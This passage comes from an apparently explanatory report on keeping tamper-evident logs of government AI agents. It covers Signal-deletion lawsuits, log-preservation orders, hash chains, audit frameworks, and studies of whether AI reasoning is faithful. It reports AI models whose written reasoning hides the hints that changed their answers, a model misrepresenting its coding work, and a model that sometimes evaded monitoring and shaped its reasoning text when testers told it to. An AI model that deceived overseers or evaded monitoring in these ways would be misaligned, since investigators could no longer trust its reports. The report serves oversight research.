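Since 2025, lawsuits over officials' use of Signal have tested how well this enforcement system works when agency heads are involved. Signal is a commercial messaging app that can automatically delete messages after a set time. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, CIA director John Ratcliffe, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials used a Signal group to discuss planned air strikes in Yemen. One participant had accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, who published an account of the chat.

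American Oversight, a nonprofit group that requests government records, sued on March 25. Two days later the government agreed to make its "best efforts" to save what remained. By then the CIA had preserved no messages from March 11 to 15, and the Treasury only those from March 15, according to American Oversight's *Who Deleted CIA Director Ratcliffe’s Signal Messages*. The DoD Office of Inspector General, which investigated Hegseth's messages, received only a partial copy from his phone. As in the MI5 case, an outsider's copy supplied what the official one lacked, and the office had to rely in part on the transcript in *The Atlantic*.

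The agencies already had written policies that Boasberg thought probably satisfied the Act. The CIA's policy, for instance, required employees who, in exceptional cases, used an unofficial account for agency business to copy the messages into an official system within 20 days. But these policies relied on officials to do the copying themselves, and if a chat deletes its messages after a week, an official who waits until the deadline has nothing left to copy.

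In June 2025 Boasberg ordered the agency heads to report any Signal chats that contained federal records at risk of deletion. The reports had to go to Rubio, who was then also the acting Archivist. Rubio had been in the Yemen chat himself, and he had to ask the attorney general to save messages from chats like it. Boasberg declined to order the agencies directly to preserve the messages, because the Act's only remedies are notification and referral. Boasberg could do nothing about messages that had already disappeared, because American Oversight had itself insisted that nobody could recover them.

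No court made a final ruling on whether the officials had broken the law. The government asked Boasberg to dismiss the case in July 2025, and by September the two sides were discussing a settlement, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth*. The agencies filed new statements about their recordkeeping on April 30, 2026. The case ended the next day, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026) reports, and American Oversight can't bring the same claims again.

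A parallel FOIA lawsuit had more practical effect. Boasberg explained that judges can order an agency to preserve documents in a FOIA case, because destroying the requested documents would leave nothing to litigate. In September 2025 another judge approved an order, agreed to by both sides, requiring the State Department to safeguard Rubio's Signal and text messages. Democracy Forward (2026), the legal group behind the case, noted in a letter to the Archives that the department had installed recordkeeping software on Rubio's government phone in July 2025, one day before a court filing was due.

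The software, LeapXpert, automatically copies messages even if a sender has set them to disappear. beSpacific's *Marco Rubio's Disappearing Signal Chat* quotes an article in *The Atlantic* reporting that the State Department then told the court, in a further declaration, that Rubio did not use automatic deletion for messages that might be federal records. *The Atlantic* cited an anonymous source who said Rubio turned it on about two months later in a chat with senior officials, and Raw Story's *Rubio's lawyers retreat in court* (2026) repeated the claim. A department official denied that Rubio made a practice of this but could not address that chat. In its settlement statement, the department said only that the software collected messages regardless of their deletion settings.

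If the software works as described, the government now has a copy whatever setting Rubio chooses. A tasking log also needs to be preserved regardless of an official's settings. But the software covers a government phone, and an official could still use a personal one.

The dispute has since moved to Congress. In November 2026 Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, demanded that five law enforcement agencies and departments preserve all such messages. According to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Puts DOJ, FBI, DHS, ICE, and Bureau of Prisons* (2026), the FBI's top lawyer had discussed a federal investigation in a Signal chat set to delete itself after one week. The other person in the chat was an associate of the president's eldest son, according to ABC News' *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like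 Signal is scrutinized* (2026). Raskin said he had obtained the exchange, so at least one copy was not deleted. The Justice Department replied that it follows all legal requirements. Raskin is due to become the committee's chairman, which would make it much easier for him to compel answers.

### Records inside the White House

If the president or his closest staff gave the instructions to an AI system, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 would apply instead. It makes official White House records public property. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice guides the executive branch, declared the whole law unconstitutional. Polantz and Sneed (2026) reported in *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies* that the White House counsel then issued guidance that covered staff emails and text messages but not every kind of electronic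 record.

On May 20 Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep complying with the Act while the case proceeds. The order covers the National Security Council, according to Straight Arrow News' *Judge rejects Trump admin's argument, orders White House records be kept*, but it doesn't bind the president or the vice president. Bates also found that the plaintiffs, historians and other groups, might have no right to sue the Archivist or the attorney general, according to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*. The order therefore wouldn't cover instructions a president typed to a personal AI adviser, but it would cover his staff's messages about the same work. The White House said at the time that it would keep fighting the case.

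### A court order against an AI company

Courts have had more success making a private company keep AI logs. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that users' deleted chats might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether or not its users agreed. The company normally erased deleted chats within 30 days.

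OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises to people outside the lawsuit. A district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case and continue saving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

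The order worked because the publishers knew OpenAI had the logs, had a pending lawsuit to which the logs were relevant, and could return to the judge if the company disobeyed. OpenAI could not classify the logs or refer the matter to its own attorney general. In the invented case, nobody outside the agency knows about the file until a newspaper prints a detail from it, so until then nobody would think to bring a lawsuit in which a court could order the log preserved.

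The order also exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version that OpenAI offered to federal agencies in 2025, and customers whose contracts provided for no data retention. An agency's supplier might therefore hold no copy even if a court ordered it to save everything. Agencies have sound security reasons for wanting no-retention contracts, but such contracts also remove a possible second custodian of the records.

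### European logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logging even when no dispute has arisen. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, migration control and the courts. Makers must design these systems to record events automatically throughout their working lives. Makers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

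Logs must record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. The general rule doesn't expressly require logs to include the wording of each instruction or the authority for it. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. These requirements are closer to a tasking log, and they show that lawmakers can specify a log's contents in some detail.

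None of these logging duties applies yet. They were to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The six-month minimum would also be too short for the hypothetical case, where the inquiry begins after two years, because an agency that kept the log only that long could lawfully have deleted it eighteen months earlier.

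A European intelligence service would not have to keep the log under this Act, which excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would apply if a police force used the same system against ordinary crime. Since the exclusion leaves the matter to each member state, national law could still require the intelligence service to keep a log.

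In the United States, President Trump's June 2026 order could still create a duty to keep tasking logs. Its governance policy and classified annex were due in early September. If only the annex contained the requirement, an agency would have to obey it, but a private group could hardly sue over an inadequate rule it wasn't allowed to read.

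## What tamper-evident logs prove, and what a log of AI work must contain

American law leaves most AI logs with the agency that made them, and an agency that can delete a log can also rewrite it. Cryptographers have spent more than thirty years developing ways to make rewriting detectable. Their methods are reliable and cost very little, but they protect only what a log contains. If the log in the invented case never recorded who gave the order, an investigator could verify every entry and still not know who gave it.

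### The hash chain

A hash function calculates the short fingerprints introduced earlier. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is one word or a thousand-page file, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

An agency could hash each log entry separately, but someone could then remove an entry and its hash together without leaving a gap. A hash chain prevents this by building each hash partly from the one before it:

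hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The table applies the formula to three entries from the evening in the invented case. The four-character hashes are made up, and real ones usually appear as 64 characters.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 21:04, agency head signs in | a41f | a41f |
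| 2. 21:06, order to compile a file on the legislator's staff | 7c02 | e95b |
| 3. 21:07, agent searches phone records | d8e6 | 13b0 |

In the last column, someone has changed the order in entry 2 so that it concerns a foreign embassy's staff. Entry 3 has the same wording as before, but its hash is different because it was calculated using the hash of entry 2. In a log of a million entries, every hash from the second onwards would change. Anyone who kept the original final hash, d8e6, can recalculate the chain and see that the new final hash doesn't match it.

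Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described such chains in a 1991 paper, "How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document." They wanted to stop people from backdating documents such as laboratory notes, even if the company that issued the timestamps helped them. In their scheme, each customer's timestamp included data from the previous customer's, so a false timestamp would have to fit between two genuine ones that other people already held.

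### Why the last hash has to leave the agency

A hash chain doesn't stop a custodian who holds all of it from altering it. The formula is public, so the custodian can change entry 2, recalculate the later hashes in seconds and discard the old ones, leaving a consistent chain. But if the agency has already sent the final hash, d8e6, to a court, the custodian needs a false log that also ends in d8e6, and nobody knows how to make one.

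In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested each layer of protection on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten positions in the log. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. Adding a hash tree (explained below) caught those as well. Neither layer could expose a fork, in which a custodian keeps two histories that begin the same way and then differ. Only hashes published outside the system exposed forks, and they did so at all ten positions.

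These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. The simulated tampering also appears to have left the later hashes unchanged. If a custodian had recalculated them, the chain would not have detected tampering at any position.

Some older designs use secret keys to protect a log on a computer that an intruder might later take over. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that the computer seal its entries with a key, regularly derive a new key from the old one, and erase the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Friday finds only Friday's key and can't work backwards to forge Thursday's entries. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a related design in 1999 that combined changing keys with a hash chain and encrypted the entries. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can check the whole log.

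Both designs assume that nobody had tampered with the computer before the intruder arrived. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume this too, and concede that nobody can trust entries written after an intruder has full control. The assumption suits a company worried about hackers, but in the invented case the agency head has authority over the computer from its first day and could order a technician to copy the first key before the system erased it. A hash held by a court remains useful because the agency head can't change it.

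If the agency sends its hash at midnight, someone who regrets an order typed at 21:06 has almost three hours to rewrite the log. Sending hashes more often shortens that time. An agency might also send its hash late, so the court would need to notice when one did not arrive on time.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check entry 2 against the final hash of a chain, a court needs every later entry in the log. A secret agency might have to show a judge thousands of unrelated operations. A hash tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids this disclosure.

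With eight entries, the software first hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Repeating the step leaves two hashes and then a single top hash, which the agency sends to the court. If the court later asks for entry 3, the agency supplies the entry and three other hashes. The court then makes the following calculation:

1. It hashes entry 3, joins the result to the hash of entry 4, and hashes the pair.
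2. It combines that result in the same way with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
3. It combines the new result with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8.

The result should equal the top hash the court already holds. If it does, the court has confirmed that entry 3 was in the log when the agency made its commitment, without reading the other seven entries.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach compared a hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. The chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event was present, while the tree needed about three kilobytes.

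A hash can still reveal a short or predictable entry. An outsider who knew the format could hash 535 versions of an entry, each naming a different member of Congress, and see which one matched. Designers prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt the full content of each entry with its own key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The software derives these keys from a short master key, and anyone who destroys it makes every entry unreadable, even if all the encrypted files survive. Who should hold the keys depends partly on the rules for classified records.

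### Proving that a log only grew

An overseer who receives a new top hash every day also needs to know that each day's log contains all of the previous day's entries, unchanged. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. The first half of Tuesday's tree should be Monday's tree. The agency supplies the hash that covers entries 5 to 8, and the overseer appends it to Monday's top hash and hashes the pair. If the result equals Tuesday's top hash, the agency has only added entries. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but it stays short even for very large logs.

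Crosby and Wallach based their design on such proofs. They treated the keeper of the log as untrustworthy and had auditors regularly ask it to prove that old entries were still there and that the log agreed with earlier versions. Their design also allowed the keeper to delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it had deleted nothing else. An agency could use this to follow a retention schedule without being able to pass off other missing entries as scheduled deletions.

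### Different logs for different readers

A custodian can pass all these checks and still deceive people by keeping two logs. The agency might show one to a court and the other to a legislative committee, adding entries to each without changing the old ones. Neither overseer would notice unless they compared the top hashes of the logs they were shown.

This problem arose on the public web, where browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a site is what it claims to be. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used one to spy on people in Iran. In 2013 Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper responded by publishing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that use hash trees to record certificates. Google can search these logs for certificates in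 its own name that it never requested.

The designers expected people who read the logs to compare what they had seen, but this is hard to organise. Later systems use outside co-signers instead. Each co-signer stores the last top hash it approved, and signs a new one after checking the proof that entries have only been added since. Readers accept a top hash only if enough co-signers have signed it. Engineers call these co-signers "witnesses", although they don't observe the work that the log records.

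If k of n co-signers must sign a log, an agency can get two conflicting logs approved only if at least 2k − n co-signers sign both. At least three co-signers would have to cheat or lose control of their keys if four of five must sign, but one is enough if only three must. Requiring more signatures makes deception harder, but then a few absent or uncooperative co-signers can hold up the log.

Co-signing suits secret agencies because the co-signers never need to read an entry. They would learn roughly how many entries the log has, which could reveal a burst of activity, but an agency could hide the burst by adding dummy entries.

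Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. They argue that, of the five methods they compared, only this one works when the parties haven't agreed in advance whom to trust. They accept that another method may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. A legislature can choose the auditor by law, so an intelligence agency would probably not need a blockchain.

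### What hashes cannot show

A valid hash proves that an entry has not changed since the hash was committed, but it doesn't prove that the entry was true. If the agency head signs in with a deputy's card and issues an order, the log will permanently attribute the order to the deputy. A hash chain protecting the accounts in the Post Office's Horizon system would have preserved the false shortfalls.

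If someone destroys the log, the court's hash cannot bring it back, but it can authenticate a surviving copy if one turns up.

Hashes also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, since the recorder can't log an action that bypasses it. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to an outsider what software is running. An overseer could then check that the agency had installed the approved version, though someone might still find a way around the recorder.

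Another partial remedy is modeled on web browsers. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that come without a signed receipt from a public log, so a false certificate is of little use unless it is logged. A database could likewise reject queries from an AI agent that did not present a receipt for a log entry. This would be most convincing for databases the agency doesn't run, such as the commercial ones in the invented case. It would not cover an agent working on data it had already loaded, which is how the FBI's filter searches escaped the audits.

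Logs can also lose entries by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log file that several programs could write to at the same time. With two programs writing, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight, 31.32% did. Software that later read the file also skipped damaged lines unless someone had set it to count them.

The agents in the invented case divide the work and run at the same time, so they could cause the same fault. If entries were lost before the software calculated the hashes, the remaining entries would pass every check. An agency with a history of such losses could also blame the fault for entries that someone deleted on purpose. Engineers can avoid the problem by sending all entries through one program that writes them in order, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do.

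### Five conditions for an audit

Tamper-evidence is one of five conditions that *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets for investigating an AI agent after the fact. The paper starts from the questions a log must help an auditor answer: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted.

**Action recoverability** requires the log to include the actions that matter in enough detail to reconstruct them. The paper measures presence and detail separately. Suppose the agents search phone records 200 times. The log lists every search but records only the database used, omitting the search term, the result and the agent's identity. Coverage is 100%, but the level of detail is only 25%, because the log has one of the four necessary facts about each search. An investigator could tell that phone records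 were searched 200 times, but not whose records they were.

**Lifecycle coverage** means recording the steps around an action, such as refusals, retries and approvals. An agent might refuse to search the staffers' debts, then comply after the agency head rewords the order. A log of only completed searches would omit the refusal, and the search would look routine.

**Policy checkability** means an auditor can tell from the log whether the agent followed a given rule. **Responsibility attribution** means the auditor can trace an action back to the person who started it, through each agent that passed it on.

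**Evidence integrity** has four levels in the paper: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. A digital signature lets outsiders check which key approved a record. This scale suits an honest operator better than a suspect one, because an agency that holds the signing key can rebuild its log and sign it again. Even the top level therefore needs a commitment held outside the agency. The paper warns that signing a log late cannot show it was intact before then, so if an agency began signing when the inquiry opened, the signatures would not show that its records from the evening of the order were unaltered.

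Coverage is also hard to measure outside a test because, as with the FBI's audits, nobody can count the missing actions by reading the log. To count them, an investigator would need a second source, such as the databases' own access logs.

### When one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when an auditor checks a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to decide. Their central proposition is that a rule is undecidable if even one field it requires is missing from every relevant entry.

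The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires every field in F_π, so nobody can decide it from a log that lacks one of them. The paper calls this "not a deep result". It is useful mainly as a warning to whoever designs the log that adding more entries cannot make up for a missing field.

The proposition is too strong for rules with several parts. Suppose a rule says that a search for an American needs both a stated legal authority and a lawyer's approval. If the log shows that the lawyer refused, an auditor can tell that the search broke the rule even if the log has no field for authority. Without that field, the auditor only loses the ability to confirm that a search complied. Treating the two requirements as separate rules solves this problem.

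### How the agent software of 2026 measures up

Nian and colleagues looked for signs that current agent software meets their conditions. A security scanner reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 critical. About 64% involved tools that accepted a language model's output without checking it.

These are security flaws, and the paper uses them as indirect evidence that the software would keep poor records. The link is plausible, since an attacker who controls an agent may also be able to falsify its log, but insecure software can still keep detailed logs. The number may also include false alarms. When the researchers scanned another agent system, OpenClaw, with a newer version of the same program, the program classified 615 of its 680 findings as probable false positives.

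More direct evidence comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts each action an agent proposes. It allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, then writes a signed and hash-chained record. In tests it blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, and Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Logging accounts for only part of that delay, which also includes sending the request over a network and evaluating the rules.

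Aegis records which agent acted but only part of the chain of requests that led to the action. In the invented case, it could show that a particular agent had searched the phone records, but not necessarily that the agency head had started the work. The same research group built all the tools behind these results and has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

### When the log is gone

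In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, the same group (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what an auditor can learn from an AI-written document after the logs have disappeared. They gave each AI agent a secret key that slightly shifted its choice of words. Readers would not notice the pattern, but an auditor with a register of the keys could calculate which agent's pattern best fitted each stretch of text and where one agent took over from another.

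The researchers tested this method on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, where each agent passed work to the next; a star, where they worked through a central agent; or a tree, where the work branched. The method attributed between 82% and 87% of the text to the correct agent. Two language models working from the text alone, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, attributed less than a third correctly. Other methods of hiding an agent's identity in its wording came much closer to the 82–87% accuracy but were worse at recovering the order in which agents had contributed.

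In a harder test, three standard methods were used to identify which agent was to blame for a failed task from transcripts with the agents' names removed. They were right at most 4% of the time. Reconstructing the names from the hidden patterns raised this to between 22% and 24%.

Even with an intact transcript, the same three methods identified the right agent only 35% to 54% of the time, and the best found the decisive step in about a quarter of cases. So an overseer who relied on software to read a complete log could still blame the wrong agent.

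Hidden patterns would be only a modest backup in the invented case. They might show that one agent wrote the pages on debts and another the pages on travel, but not who had asked for either. The method works only if the agency sets up its agents honestly and the register of keys survives. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. An agency head who wanted to hide the file's origin could ask another model to rewrite all thirty pages.

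### Designs for what to record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses on a model's history rather than its individual actions. The log it describes records how an organisation trained, tested, approved and installed the model, and every later change to its settings. Human decisions get their own entries. An entry for an approval or waiver must name the person responsible and state the reason and limits.

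The inspector general could use a record of this kind to identify which version of the model was running on the evening of the order, and so which version to test. But the design was not intended to capture each search or each request between agents. The sample software stores hashes of what users send to the model, with an optional short preview. A hash of the agency head's order could confirm that a saved copy matched the original, but it would not reveal the wording.

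Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their log leaves some things out, using the example of a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The log would show which version was running and who approved it. The bank would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice, but an AI-staffed agency would have few staff to interview.

The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built follows each action more closely. Its eight fields cover:

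- the action the model proposed
- the rules the software checked and the result
- any human approval, with the approver's identity
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and data the agent had drawn on
- the versions of the software involved
- which agent requested the work, and within what limits

The recorder labels the proposed action "intent", meaning the tool the model selected and the details it supplied, not why a person wanted the work done. None of the eight fields is specifically for the words of the person who gave the agent its task. The design also omits the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because formats vary between models. Experiments would be needed to test whether such reasoning is truthful.

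Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the safety check applied to a harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry. An overseer with a small staff is more likely to read one entry than 79. However, the researchers wrote both the scenario and the queries, so an investigator who didn't know what to look for would probably do less well.

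### What logging costs

Published measurements give an agency little reason to reject tamper-evident logs as too slow. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system that checks AI agents' requests to use tools, reports the lowest figure, 0.73 microseconds (millionths of a second) to write each hash-chained record.

| System | What the figure covers | Median time, unless noted | Storage per event |
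|---|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Hash-chained record only | 0.73 microseconds (reported latency) | Not given |
| *Agent Flight Recorder*, plain log | Ordinary text entry, for comparison | 20 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| *Agent Flight Recorder*, full version | Structured entry, chain, tree and preparation of outside commitments | 48 microseconds | 512 bytes |
| Aegis | Entire check before an action, including its record | 8,300 microseconds | Not given |
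| Ojewale and colleagues | Model history and approvals | No measurement | No measurement |

The figures come from different machines and cover different tasks, so they don't show which design is fastest. Ojewale and colleagues describe their overhead as modest but publish no timings. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested mostly simulated work, though they found a similar pattern in 38 actions from a real coding agent. In their full version, about one entry in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software was closing a batch and preparing its commitment.

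Each entry takes 48 microseconds of computing and 512 bytes of storage, so a million entries a day would take 48 seconds and about half a gigabyte. Copies of the documents the agents read could take far more space, and the agency would have to protect them all.

Outside commitments are also cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed prices for the fees. At one entry per second, the cheaper option would leave a custodian about 100 seconds to rewrite an entry. Sending the hash to a court's computer would cost almost nothing.

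### A minimum entry for the invented case

None of these designs has a separate field for the legal basis that a person claims when giving an order. An approval with a written reason, as in the design by Ojewale and colleagues, comes closest. Under compliance guidance that Jing summarises, a log should identify the person who authorised an action, but an investigator can't learn from a name which law that person relied on.

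A tasking log for the invented case would need at least the fields below. The first five would come from the agency head's order. The agents would add entries as they worked, each with the number of the order the work was for.

| Field | Example from that evening | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Number, time and previous hash | 2; 21:06; a41f | Where the entry belongs in the sequence |
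| Person and sign-in method | Agency head's account; identity card and PIN | Whose account gave the order |
| Exact words | "Compile a file on whom the legislator's staff call, where they travel and what they owe" | What the order was |
| Authority | "Counterintelligence: possible foreign recruitment" | What legal basis the agency head claimed at the time |
| Originating order | None, because a person started the task | Which order led to each later search |
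| Agent and model version | Search agent 4, with its exact version and settings | Which system an overseer should test |
| Action and data | Search of phone records, with the names entered and records opened | Whose private information the agents saw |
| Checks and objections | Agent asks for a legal basis; agency head types "proceed" | Whether anything in the system resisted, and how the agency head replied |
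| Output and recipients | Hash and stored copy of each draft and the final file; one printout | What the file contained and where it went |

The log should also record who filled in each field, and the authority field should accept only what a person has typed or selected. Otherwise an investigator could mistake an AI agent's guess for the agency head's own claim.

Suppose the designers leave that field out. A rule allows agents to search Americans' records only if the person giving the order has already stated a legal authority. The log shows whose records the agents opened and when, but unless the order happened to mention an authority, nobody can tell whether the agency head had one in mind, or whether the searches that evening followed the rule. When the inspector general asks two years later, the agency head can consult a lawyer, choose the most suitable authority and claim to have relied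 on it all along.

A compulsory field prevents this even if the agency head leaves it blank, because a blank entry is itself a violation. If the agency head enters a false reason, the log can't show that it is false, but a court's commitment fixes the story from that night onwards. An investigator can then look for evidence dated before 21:06 that the supposed foreign approach took place, such as a report from another agency or a message in a separate system.

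## Experiments on whether an AI system can testify about its own conduct

A compulsory field in the log would preserve the reason the agency head gave for the order, but an investigator would still want to question somebody who was involved. In the invented case, the only ones left to question are the AI agents, which received the order, chose the searches and wrote the thirty pages. An investigator could read the reasoning they wrote as they worked, ask them later to explain it, or give them the same order again and watch what they do. Researchers have tested versions of all three methods, and have also studied whether an agent would report wrongdoing before anyone asked.

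### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. If this text gave the real reasons for each step, logs of it would give investigators much of what they now get from witnesses. Researchers test whether it does by introducing something meant to influence the model and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

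In the best-known test of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. If a model changed its answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the change, and an accurate account of the reasoning should have mentioned it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in such cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is candid.

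Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public. He used 498 questions and ran the models 41,832 times. In 10,276 runs, a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint had suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these runs, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was not consistently higher for larger models, and it also varied with the type of hint.

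| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

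The professor's opinion is the closest match to the invented case. An agent might search the staffers' phone records mainly because the agency head asked, but cite foreign recruitment in its reasoning. In Young's experiment, this sort of deference appeared in the reasoning only a little more than half the time.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers classify the reasoning. Young's main figures come from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, put the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% in the main figures. Much of the reasoning apparently mentioned the professor without acknowledging that the professor's view had determined the answer. An investigator could face the same ambiguity if an agent's reasoning mentioned who wanted the file and then gave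 an unrelated justification.

Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint. The weakest hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance caused a similar number for each of the other hints, the result for the earlier-conversation hint would be affected most, because that hint changed only 650 answers.

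The models still mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers to users, by about 87.5% to 28.6% in a rougher count based on keywords. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A log that omits the reasoning, as the recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues does, would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements.

A model's stated reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' responses to ordinary test questions, such as different lines of reasoning in reply to contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

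An incomplete account can still help an investigator, as incomplete testimony from a human witness often does. Multiple-choice questions are also a hard test of candour, because a model can often answer them without writing much down. A model should write down more of its reasoning during a long task that requires planning, although that depends on how much it can plan without writing.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

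OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and called it its most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can tell, from the evidence a model leaves, what it did and whether it misbehaved.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a planted hint had changed its answer. The second model did worse than it had with Sol's reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length. It remained in two sets of tests, where Astra's reasoning gave a seemingly independent justification for an answer that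 the planted information had influenced. The hint experiments found the same failure in older models.

Astra also needs less written reasoning than Sol to solve hard problems. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics without letting them write out any reasoning. By the institute's measure, Astra could handle problems equivalent to 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the less an investigator can learn from its chain of thought.

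Astra was also better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The reasoning is therefore a less independent source, because the agency head who gives the order could also dictate how the agents write about it. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to, though apparently not on tasks that required extended written reasoning.

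OpenAI stressed that its most worrying findings came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra's final reports were also more accurate. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. An agency that replaced Sol with Astra might therefore get more honest reports but less informative reasoning.

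The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's reported use of a "looped" design, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, alarmed safety experts. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning nobody could read. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

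### Asking the agents afterwards

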